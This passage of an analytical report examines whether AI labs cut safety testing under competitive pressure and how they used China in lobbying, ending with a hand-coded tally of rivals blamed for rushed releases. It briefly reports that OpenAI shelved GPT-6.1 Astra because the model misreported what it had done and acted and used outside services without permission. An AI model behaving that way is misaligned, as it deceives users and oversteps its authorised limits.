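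*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to continue training, because it was trying to catch up with Anthropic at the time.

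Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry agreed on safety standards. But he also gave a reason to train much smarter models quickly, to build systems that could defend against dangerous AI. Kahn called this argument circular. The argument also means a company could keep hurrying for what it considers safety reasons, even if no competitor was close.

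Later that month OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

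OpenAI's decision is the clearest case against the idea that a rival forces a company to release. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before news of the decision, and OpenAI still gave up a more capable model. OpenAI's testers found the faults before the launch and its managers acted on them, as Google's reviewers had wanted their own managers to do with Bard.

But OpenAI had other reasons to hold GPT-6.1 back. It had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, so customers already had a new model. They would also have disliked GPT-6.1's faults, because a business doesn't want an agent that lies about its work or uses services without permission. The decision would be stronger evidence of restraint if the model had pleased customers but could have helped a few people build a biological weapon, because a company under pressure has more to lose by withholding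 a model like that.

### Anthropic's delays

According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. He dated the delay from February to June and thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The delay began in the same month as Anthropic's new condition and is consistent with it, since by Amodei's account the company had a lead to give up. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had been two weeks behind.

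On 30 November Amodei announced another delay, this time moving the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment, that no incident had caused the decision, and that the delay would continue if progress was too slow. Anthropic had moved dozens of people from training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 more toward that work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It had also put off the general release of some advanced models until it could detect misuse better.

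The six-week delay may be a larger concession than it sounds. WPXI reported that METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic loses as much progress in six weeks of delay as it would have lost in 12 weeks a year earlier. However, smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for part of the lost progress, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

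Anthropic's competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which doesn't report how long Google tested them. Anthropic had warned investors, in the document it filed before its stock market listing, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted by Tech Trenches.

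Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Its author points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing, so the essay presented old news as a new safety measure. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

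Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. Investors are said to have pushed for a faster release of o1, but if they reward a company for appearing careful, they don't always push it to hurry.

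Starting training six weeks later doesn't give Anthropic's testers more time with the finished model. They will have the same amount of time if the launch also moves back six weeks, and could have less if Anthropic tries to recover the lost weeks because Google or OpenAI has moved ahead.

### What the companies gave up

The delays of 2026 cost the companies time and probably revenue, but each company still had something to offer or continue.

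| Period in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason given | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | Safety | Access for selected partners from April |
| June | OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | Access for a small group of partners |
| August | Some of OpenAI's training | The attack on Hugging Face | The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September |
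| September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| November onwards | Anthropic's next pretraining run and some general releases | Security, alignment and misuse | Smaller-scale research and existing models |

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 in 2026 but went ahead with GPT-4o in 2024, when it feared that Google would seem to overtake it. This could be partly because a company can delay a release more easily when it already has a recent model on sale. OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face attack when it withheld GPT-6.1, and another incident would have damaged it more than a missed launch. Competition was at least as strong in 2026 as in 2024, so the difference probably lay in how much OpenAI could lose by going ahead.

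Amodei believes companies can also push each other towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that the commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real" and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

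Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic gets others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better practices. He thinks the better practices don't justify the race, because even the best current ones are inadequate and a company in second place can still set a good example. Amodei agrees that a company in second place can do so, but says its example has less influence.

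OpenAI responded to Amodei's essay within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, UA.News reported. Their proposal concerned future systems and didn't commit OpenAI to giving testers more time with its next model. Amodei had also concluded that voluntary steps weren't enough, and wanted Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders.

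## What the companies said about China over the same years

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told the American government and public that the United States had to stay ahead of its foreign competitors, which usually meant China. They asked for power stations, chip controls, favourable copyright rules and fewer state laws. In their main statements from those years, none of them said that Chinese competition required shorter safety tests. Anthropic cited a Chinese model as a reason for the government to do more testing.

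### Altman's article of July 2024

Sam Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024, about two weeks after the newspaper reported on the hurried testing of GPT-4o. He argued that if authoritarian governments took the lead in AI, they would force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. As evidence that such governments were trying to take the lead, he cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, The Decoder reported.

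Altman wanted four things, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024):

- **Security.** Companies and the government should develop defences against the theft of models and training data.
- **Infrastructure.** The country needed many more data centres and power plants.
- **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should make clear how it would control exports and foreign investment, and which chips, data and code could go into data centres abroad.
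- **Global governance.** He suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or like ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses.

None of these is a request for lighter safety rules. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* still found an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a group that lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules, thought better cybersecurity and export controls were not enough, according to Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. But the four requests leave out testing before release, which an agency with the powers of the nuclear inspectors could have required and one like ICANN could not.

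The request for security is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's own conduct, because the company had a security weakness it could have fixed without the government's help. William Saunders later testified that weak access controls would have let OpenAI's engineers steal its best models.

### Amodei on DeepSeek and chips

After DeepSeek released R1, the companies could point to a specific Chinese product. Altman responded to R1 in a post on 27 January 2025, promising to bring some releases forward. Anthropic's chief executive also responded, with an essay about chips that Willison (2025) linked to on 29 January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

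In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called many claims about the threat to American AI leadership "greatly overstated". He estimated that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, so he had expected someone to build a cheaper model around then. He thought it was new for a Chinese company to do so first. He found R1 less innovative than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, because R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

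In arguing for chip controls, he predicted that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the two countries might be equal in AI, but China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies would lead for a time, and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

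DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips. Amodei thought this did not show that export controls had failed, because smuggling tens of thousands of chips is much easier than smuggling millions. He wanted the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a chip that American companies could still legally sell there.

Amodei argued that the national lead depends on how many chips each country has over several years. He didn't mention launch dates or testing time, but by his reasoning it makes little difference whether an American company releases a model in April or May, so DeepSeek's success was no reason to shorten a test.

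### Three submissions to the White House

The Trump administration asked for proposals for an AI Action Plan in February 2025. Anthropic replied on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google replied on 13 March. All three wanted the government to help expand the energy supply, but they disagreed about chips and used China differently in their arguments.

OpenAI relied on China the most. Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He thought R1 was at best as good as several American models, but that it showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He made these main requests:

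- **Less state regulation.** Companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government would be exempt from state rules on the safety of the most advanced models, such as California's SB 1047. Legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills in the states that year.
- **Copyright.** American companies should be free to train models on copyrighted works under the doctrine of fair use. If only Chinese developers had this freedom, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over."
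- **Chips.** The government should keep advanced chips from China but make it easier for more friendly countries to buy them.
- **Energy and public money.** He supported tax credits, loans and guaranteed government purchases, and wanted faster permits and some exemptions from environmental review.

Meyer (2025) put copyright and the state bills in the headline of *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. The exemption from state laws is the request that could affect testing most. Lehane wanted cooperation with federal testers to be "purely voluntary and optional". If Congress had accepted both parts of this proposal, a state could not have made a participating company test its models for longer, and the federal government would not have. Companies already decided for themselves how long to test, so the exemption would have protected that freedom without shortening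 any particular test.

Lehane did use China to argue for speeding up one check, the federal government's security approval of AI providers. He complained that approval took 12 to 18 months, while private businesses took one to three months. He pointed to China's ambitious plans for using AI in its government and military, and proposed temporary waivers that would let agencies use new tools about a year earlier. The approval process protects government data from leaks and hackers, and is separate from the tests for dangerous abilities that OpenAI runs before it releases a model.

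Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a passage about patents. In its public summary, Google spoke of a "global AI competition" but named no competing country. It wanted fair use, more research funding and a federal law that would override state laws on the most advanced models. It also objected that the Biden administration's latest rule on chip exports placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers, of which Google is one.

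Google's main complaint about testing was that foreign governments might require "duplicative pre-deployment testing" before a company could sell a model in their countries. It wanted companies to work with their home governments on narrow tests for national security risks, and other governments to accept the results. This could save a company weeks if several countries would otherwise test the same model one after another. But fewer independent testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would have a chance to find what the first ones missed.

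Google described model cards as "already an industry norm" and suggested that the government encourage them. Twelve days later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

Anthropic (2025) wanted the tightest controls on China. It asked the government to restrict the H20 and to require anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries that hosted more than 50,000 American chips. It wanted to lower the number of chips some countries could order without review, which was then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million. It also proposed that the United States add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027.

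Anthropic used DeepSeek's R1 to argue for more testing. Its staff had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questions were obviously malicious. They did not think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security, but thought a later model might be. Anthropic therefore wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic. It thought the government should require companies to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them.

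These requests did not commit Anthropic to longer testing windows. Outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4, which came out later that year.

In *Securing America's compute advantage* (30 April 2025), Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to strengthen the chip rule that Google had criticised. When the White House published its plan, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but still wanted strict export controls and rules on transparency.

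### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025, 22 days after OpenAI released o3. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he wrote that American AI had to prevail over an "authoritarian" version, but did not name China. He mainly called for more chips, energy and data centres, and repeated a phrase from his 2024 article, "infrastructure is destiny".

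He also wrote that OpenAI would "red-team relentlessly and lead the industry in transparency". He wrote this within four weeks of the testers' complaints about o3 and the release of GPT-4.1 without a system card.

When Senator Ted Cruz asked how far China was behind, Altman said it was hard to tell, "but I would say not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025). He also told the senators that OpenAI needed "the space to innovate and to move quickly", Tech Brew (2025) reported. Otherwise, he said, people would choose a better product from somebody who was "not stymied in the same way". He probably meant a foreign company, since federal rules would apply equally to his American competitors. But he was arguing against restrictive regulation in general and didn't mention how long a model needed testing.

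Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that Altman and some other industry leaders were now resisting regulation more forcefully, a notable shift. When Cruz asked about preventing states from regulating AI for ten years, Altman replied that one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded great (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*).

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, instead wanted the federal government to lead "in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews". But he also made the hearing's most direct argument for moving quickly to compete with China. His written testimony described the United States and China as competing to spread their technology abroad, and said "the fastest first mover" would probably win that part of the race. Smith used this reasoning to ask for looser limits on exports to trusted data centres,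 though a company could also use it to defend an early launch.

After the hearing, Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether one of the board's core responsibilities was to make sure OpenAI tested its models thoroughly before release. Altman answered that OpenAI did extensive safety testing and that a board committee oversaw major releases. He did not say that competition with China limited the time available for testing.

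Senator Marsha Blackburn quoted OpenAI's warning about China's unrestricted access to data and asked Altman whether the United States should treat intellectual property more as China does. Altman wanted the same policy that Lehane had requested in March, but he defended fair use as part of the American legal tradition and didn't mention China.

### Proposals in 2026

By June 2026 Google wanted more oversight than it had wanted in March 2025, when it complained that policymakers paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed an industry-funded regulator for the most advanced models, under government supervision. Before releasing a materially new model, developers would have to confirm to the regulator that they had met the appropriate testing standards. Independent auditors would check every year whether companies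 followed their own safety frameworks.

Google wanted the regulator's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". This is the closest any of these companies came to saying that foreign competition should affect checks before a launch. Google did not name China in that passage or propose a shorter test. But a developer could use the wording to argue against a long review, even if its real concern was another American company.

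On 27 July, Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he wanted to slow China's development of powerful downloadable models but did not support banning such models. Stricter controls on China could help American companies regain any lead they lost through longer testing.

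The day after Amodei's call, Mark Zuckerberg argued for making powerful AI widely available, so that a few companies and governments could not control the future. Axios described Altman as trying to take both sides of the dispute.

### Launches and statements in order

| Date | Launch or testing report | Policy statement and main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | |
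| July 2024 | The Washington Post reports on GPT-4o's week of tests | |
| 25 July 2024 | | Altman's article: security, infrastructure, clear export rules, a global body |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI launches o1 | |
| Late January 2025 | Altman promises earlier releases after R1 | Amodei's essay: chip controls |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI launches deep research without a system card | |
| 6 March 2025 | | Anthropic's submission: chip controls, energy, government testing |
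| 13 March 2025 | | OpenAI's and Google's submissions: fewer state laws, fair use, energy |
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | |
| 8 May 2025 | | Altman's testimony: infrastructure, light federal regulation |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a system card | |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | |
| June 2026 | | Google's paper: a supervised regulator and checks before launch |
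| 27 July 2026 | | Amodei: mandatory testing, controls on chips and distillation |

The dates don't show that companies raised China to distract from their launches. The White House asked for the submissions, and the Senate chose the subject of the hearing. Altman's article is the only one of these statements whose timing looks suspicious. It appeared two weeks after the Post's report, which could easily be a coincidence.

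The two sets of statements don't contradict each other. Altman could believe that the United States had to stay ahead of China and still launch GPT-4o on 13 May because Google's conference opened the next day. OpenAI did not tell senators that China forced it to hurry GPT-4o, which would have conflicted with its staff blaming Google.

The difference in emphasis still matters because a senator who relied on the May 2025 hearing would have thought that OpenAI mainly feared a Chinese company. He might then have opposed a mandatory testing period for fear of helping China, although the companies had given him no evidence that Chinese competition had led them to shorten their tests.

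### China as a lobbying argument

Many critics think the companies talked about China because it helped them get what they already wanted. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, for example, points out that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek became known.

OpenAI's record supports this. Altman asked for data centres and power plants six months before DeepSeek released R1. The company's opposition to state safety rules also predated R1, since it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Altman's answer to Blackburn suggests that its position on copyright did not depend on China either.

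The companies' views on chip export limits also followed their business interests. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing around the world, and both wanted looser limits. Anthropic mostly sells access to its own models, so it had less to lose from tighter limits. If the danger from China had determined their positions, the companies would probably have agreed more about how to counter it.

Executives also seem to find it easier to blame a Chinese competitor in public than an American one. Altman openly linked OpenAI's faster releases to DeepSeek, but his colleagues denied that Google's Gemini 3 had prompted the release of GPT-5.2, despite his memo to staff. Admitting to a rush against Google would invite Congress to make both companies wait, which it can't do to DeepSeek.

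Amodei has been more open about competition within the United States, and has acknowledged that Anthropic could be ruined if it waited while competitors released better models. But he did not blame a particular American company for shortening Anthropic's tests.

Lobbying does not fully explain what the companies said about China. Tech Brew observed that even AI safety groups tended to argue in terms of national security, so people who wanted stricter rules had also learned which arguments policymakers in Washington would listen to. Lehane was also right that an American state can enforce its laws more easily against a company in San Francisco than one in Hangzhou, even though OpenAI stood to benefit from the conclusion he drew.

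### Days and months

The companies may equally have been sincere in both cases, because a launch date and a national lead involve very different lengths of time. Nobody quoted here has made this argument in full, but its main figures come from Amodei. He estimates that the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A company worried about losing customers this spring would naturally watch the American competitor that could overtake it by then.

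If DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind in January 2025, as he had earlier estimated, two more weeks of testing would have used up only between a fifteenth and a twentieth of the American lead. But delaying GPT-4o by just two days would have lost OpenAI its chance to upstage Google. The China argument can therefore be serious and still explain very little about why GPT-4o's testers had only a week.

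Even that calculation probably overstates the harm from a delay. A company can keep developing its next model while it tests the current one, so the country's technical progress doesn't have to stop. The company loses revenue that it may need for chips, but the delay also gives Chinese developers less time to learn from the new model's answers, a practice Amodei wanted the government to restrict. Anyone worried about Chinese competition therefore has a reason to keep some models private for longer.

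The calculation depends on the size of the lead. If Altman was right that it was "not a huge amount of time", and it was only three months, two weeks would be about a sixth of it, a more serious loss, particularly if slower releases also slowed research. But Altman and OpenAI cited automation and technical progress to defend the short tests of o3, not this reasoning.

Amodei's policy proposals are the best evidence that the China argument is sincere. He is a former OpenAI employee who, according to Willison, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 there. Unlike the departing staff who criticised OpenAI over safety, he has made competition with China central to his proposals. He has also asked for mandatory testing, which would bind his own company. He isn't disinterested, since chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but he would be unlikely to ask for mandatory testing if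 he used China only to escape regulation.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because its warnings about China came with requests for fewer restrictions. Altman may well have believed the warnings. OpenAI put China at the centre of its request for copyright freedom because it was lobbying. The threat from China had little to do with GPT-4o's launch date, because moving a launch by a few days matters little in a race measured in months. Internal messages from the weeks before o3's release would be better evidence of Altman's motives than any of his public statements, especially if they showed whether OpenAI's managers were watching DeepSeek or Google when they set the date.

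## A count of the rivals named in the reports

Sources described eight major releases between 2023 and 2025 as rushed. Insiders blamed the rush on a named American competitor in two of these releases and on a Chinese competitor in none. If explanations from companies, reporters, critics and litigants are included, American competitors were named in three releases and Chinese competitors in two. Most often, people blamed competition without naming a competitor.

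These figures come from an original count by one coder, not from a published content analysis. Another person using the rules below could reach slightly different totals, because several of the coding decisions were close.

### Rules for the count

1. **Count episodes, not articles.** An episode is one release, or a group of releases close together. It qualifies if a source says that the company gave testers less time, hurried or overruled an internal review, or released the model before its safety report. An early launch alone does not qualify.
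2. **Record the step affected.** This is the testing window, the internal review or the safety report.
3. **Record who named the cause.** The options are insider, company, reporter, outside critic and litigant. An executive speaking in public counts as the company. An internal email or memo by the same executive counts as insider evidence.
4. **Record only the rival that the source named.** If a source says "competitors", the entry is unnamed competition, even if the coder feels sure who they are. A business partner is not a rival.
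5. **Record how directly the source named it.** A direct source says the company hurried this release for this reason. An indirect source describes the pressure on the company within two months of the release, without tying it to the safety checks. Remarks about the whole industry count only if the speaker was commenting on the release.
6. **Allow several causes.** Each cause counts once per episode, however many people mention it.
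7. **Ignore retellings as evidence.** If two retellings disagree about what the original sources said, only the part they share counts as the sources' view.
8. **Record the company's reply.** A denial does not delete the cause.

The fourth rule, against filling in a rival's name that a source leaves out, affects the totals most. Tech Justice Law Project wrote in a press release about the ChatGPT lawsuits that OpenAI had cut GPT-4o's testing "to beat Google's Gemini to market". In the Carrier complaint, which Tech Justice Law Project published in June 2026, the lawyers blamed only "competition from other AI companies". They probably meant Google there too, but a coder who added the name would have to do the same for anonymous testers, and it is much harder to guess which rivals they meant.

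The third rule separates what executives tell the public from what they tell their staff. Public explanations may be aimed partly at investors or lawmakers. Internal messages can be self-serving too, but staff usually know enough about the company to notice a false explanation.

### How DeepSeek got into the o3 story

Reporters often add a rival's name when they retell a story that left it out. Bloomberg's investigation of Bard, as reprinted in Insurance Journal, opens with Google's "race to keep up with the competition". Digital Trends' *Google’s ChatGPT rival is an ethical mess, say Google’s own workers* changed this to a "frantic attempt to catch up with ChatGPT". The change was harmless because employees had separately told The New York Times that Google took risks because of ChatGPT's success.

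Within a week of the Financial Times's April 2025 report on o3's safety testing, some outlets that summarised it blamed American companies for the shortened testing, and others blamed DeepSeek.

Coverage named DeepSeek almost at once. On the morning of 11 April, Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* mentioned "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek" in a sentence beginning "The report comes as". Outlets commonly use that phrase to add their own background, and Investing.com didn't credit the remark to the Financial Times or its sources. Other summaries from that day named no rival in their openings. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cited a race towards powerful AI, and ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025) cited pressure to release new models rapidly.

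Three days later, the technology site ZDNET said the testers themselves attributed the rush to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead, particularly while rivals "like Chinese AI startup DeepSeek" were advancing with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The same text appears in *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), on the website of Jikguard, a company that sells anti-cheating software for games. One sentence in that copy has a gap where ZDNET's name should be.

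It isn't clear whether ZDNET got its mention of DeepSeek from Investing.com. The Chinese company had been in the news since January, so two writers could easily have named it independently.

The wording kept changing as others copied it. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), published the same day, follows ZDNET almost sentence for sentence, but it says the rush "is attributed" to OpenAI's wish for an edge, so readers can't tell who made the claim. ZDNET had said that DeepSeek's progress made an existing rivalry more urgent, but TechBriefly's second article on the story, on 16 April, described models from companies like DeepSeek as the competition OpenAI faced.

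Windows Central was more careful, though readers may come away with a similar impression. It credited the Financial Times with the claim that OpenAI wanted to keep its lead, then mentioned DeepSeek in the next sentence without attributing the point to the newspaper. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble* combined the two lists and blamed Meta, Google, DeepSeek and xAI.

| Article | Rivals named | Who blames them, according to the article |
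|---|---|---|
| Investing.com | DeepSeek | The outlet, as background |
| ZDNET | DeepSeek | The Financial Times's sources |
| Jikguard | DeepSeek | The same, in a copy of ZDNET's text |
| TechBriefly, 14 April | DeepSeek | Nobody in particular |
| TechBriefly, 16 April | DeepSeek | Nobody in particular |
| Windows Central | DeepSeek | The outlet, next to a claim it credits to the newspaper |
| The Decoder | Meta, Google, xAI | The Financial Times's sources |
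| City AM | Google, Meta, xAI | The outlet |
| The Digital Speaker | Meta, Google, DeepSeek, xAI | The outlet |

Seven of the nine articles mention DeepSeek, and three mention American companies. This count would make DeepSeek look like the main cause of the rush, but it rests on a single newspaper report. At least three of the seven mentions of DeepSeek, and probably four, come from one sentence in ZDNET.

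The American list has better support because The Decoder and City AM give the same three names, and neither article seems to copy the other. The Decoder attributes the names to the sources, while City AM lists the companies without attributing them to anyone. None of the testers quoted in The Decoder, City AM, Windows Central or ZDNET names a competitor. The only tester who gave a reason in those quotations cited "more demand".

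The Decoder and ZDNET agree only that the sources blamed competition. The count therefore lists demand and unnamed competition as the insiders' explanations for o3, and attributes the naming of Meta, Google and xAI to the reporters. It also lists DeepSeek as a reporter's explanation, because Jeremy Kahn named it in Fortune among several pressures on OpenAI when o3 came out, and his article did not retell the Financial Times report. The other o3 entries rest on summaries of that report, so anyone repeating the count should start with the newspaper's own wording.

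### The releases

| Release | Step affected | Causes and who named them | How directly | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Internal review | OpenAI or Microsoft (insiders, litigant); unnamed competition (insiders) | Direct | It was a limited experiment |
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Internal review | Unnamed competition (insider, company) | Indirect | Experts across the company had worked on it |
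| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testing window | Google (insiders, litigants); launch date (insiders); investors and unnamed competition (litigants) | Direct | Only safety and readiness decide the date |
| o1, 2024 | Internal review | Investors and unnamed competition (one insider) | Direct | The evaluation was rigorous |
| o3-mini and deep research, 2025 | Safety report | DeepSeek (company) | Indirect | None on the late report |
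| o3, 2025 | Testing window | Demand and unnamed competition (insiders); Meta, Google and xAI (reporters); DeepSeek (reporter) | Direct, except DeepSeek | Automated tests saved time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Safety report | Unnamed competition (insider, critics, reporters); politics (reporters) | Indirect | The tests were done and the model was experimental |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Safety report | None | None | None, but an adviser said tests had taken place |
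| GPT-5.2, 2025 (not counted) | Launch date only | Google (insider); unnamed competition (reporter) | Indirect | Google was not the reason for the date |

Bing was the hardest release to classify. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT's success had made both Microsoft and Google willing to take greater risks (reproduced by apicciano in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*). ChatGPT was made by a competitor of Google but a partner of Microsoft, so the passage identifies a domestic rival for Bard but not for Bing.

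People at Microsoft spoke of a race without naming a competitor. "The race starts today," Satya Nadella told reporters at the Bing launch, as quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*. Sam Schillace argued in an internal email that the first company with a product would win. Google was the obvious competitor because it dominated search, but under the rules, coders can't add a competitor that the speaker didn't name.

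GPT-4o has the longest list of causes because so many people described it. The Washington Post's three sources, in the Sun Journal reprint, blamed the May launch date. Fortune's sources attributed that date to Google's conference, and this count includes both causes.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only insider evidence is Sergey Brin's memo about growing competition. Brin didn't mention the release or its safety report, so the evidence is indirect. A coder who wanted a closer connection could reasonably exclude both the memo and Schillace's email.

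GPT-5.2 appears in the table but not in the totals, because the evidence of a rush concerns only its launch date.

No release from 2026 qualifies either. The outside testers who told Axios in July that they were getting days instead of weeks for testing didn't tie the complaint to a particular model. If they had, their account would add another case in which competition was blamed but no rival was named, and only on the reporter's word.

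Chinese competitors feature more prominently in a 2026 case, which the count excludes because a government shortened the review window. A 2 June executive order asked developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, down from 90 days. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Trump was trying to keep American companies close to Washington without slowing them down while open-weight rivals moved fast. The article lists new models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but also one from Google. The review was voluntary, and the order didn't tell companies to spend fewer days on their own tests.

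A stricter count might include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card, and GPT-4 Turbo, which Elon Musk's lawyer said had skipped a safety review. Neither release was blamed on a rival in the accounts discussed earlier, so adding them would increase only the number of episodes without a named cause.

Companies usually defended their testing but didn't address why it was reportedly shortened. OpenAI told Axios that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o, which doesn't explain why the launch had to be on 13 May. If a company doesn't deny a source's claim about a rival, that is weak evidence for the claim, because the company's lawyers may prefer not to discuss motives at all.

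### The totals

| Cause | Episodes, all sources | Episodes, insiders only |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed competition | 6 | 5 |
| Domestic rival | 3 | 2 |
| Foreign rival | 2 | 0 |
| Investors | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed launch date | 1 | 1 |
| Customer demand | 1 | 1 |
| Politics | 1 | 0 |
| No cause named | 1 | 2 |

The columns add up to more than eight because an episode can have several causes. The episodes attributed to domestic rivals are Bard, GPT-4o and o3, and insiders are the source for the first two. Those attributed to foreign rivals are o3 and the pair of o3-mini and deep research.

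Counting unnamed rivals as American would raise the number of episodes with American rivals from three to six. That assumption is probably right for Bing and o1, whose makers competed mainly with other American companies at the time. It is less certain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Brin wrote his memo five weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

The insider totals depend heavily on a few decisions. Each of the following changes would alter a total by one.

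| Change to the coding | New insider total |
|---|---|
| Treat Google as Bing's named rival | Domestic: 3 |
| Accept that o3's testers named Meta, Google and xAI | Domestic: 3 |
| Include GPT-5.2 | Domestic: 3 |
| Accept that o3's testers named DeepSeek | Foreign: 1 |
| Treat Altman's public post about DeepSeek as insider evidence | Foreign: 1 |

A coder who made only the last two changes would count two domestic and two foreign episodes, while one who made only the first three would count five domestic episodes and no foreign ones. Under most readings, then, insiders blame American rivals more often than foreign ones, but the counts can be equal.

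The decision most open to challenge is counting Altman's post as a company statement rather than insider evidence, since he ran OpenAI and knew more about its release dates than any tester. Under the same rules, his internal memo about Gemini 3 would count as insider evidence if GPT-5.2 qualified, which seems to favour the American explanation. A reader who finds this unfair could include both the post and the memo, which would give three domestic episodes and one foreign one.

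The totals also give every episode the same weight, although the strength of the evidence varies greatly. One anonymous person explained why Altman wanted to release o1, while The New York Times and Bloomberg between them cited more than 30 current and former employees on Bard, some of whom may have spoken to both. Weighting by the number of sources would not solve this, because well-covered releases would then dominate the totals, much as ZDNET's copies dominated the story about o3.

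### Agreement between coders

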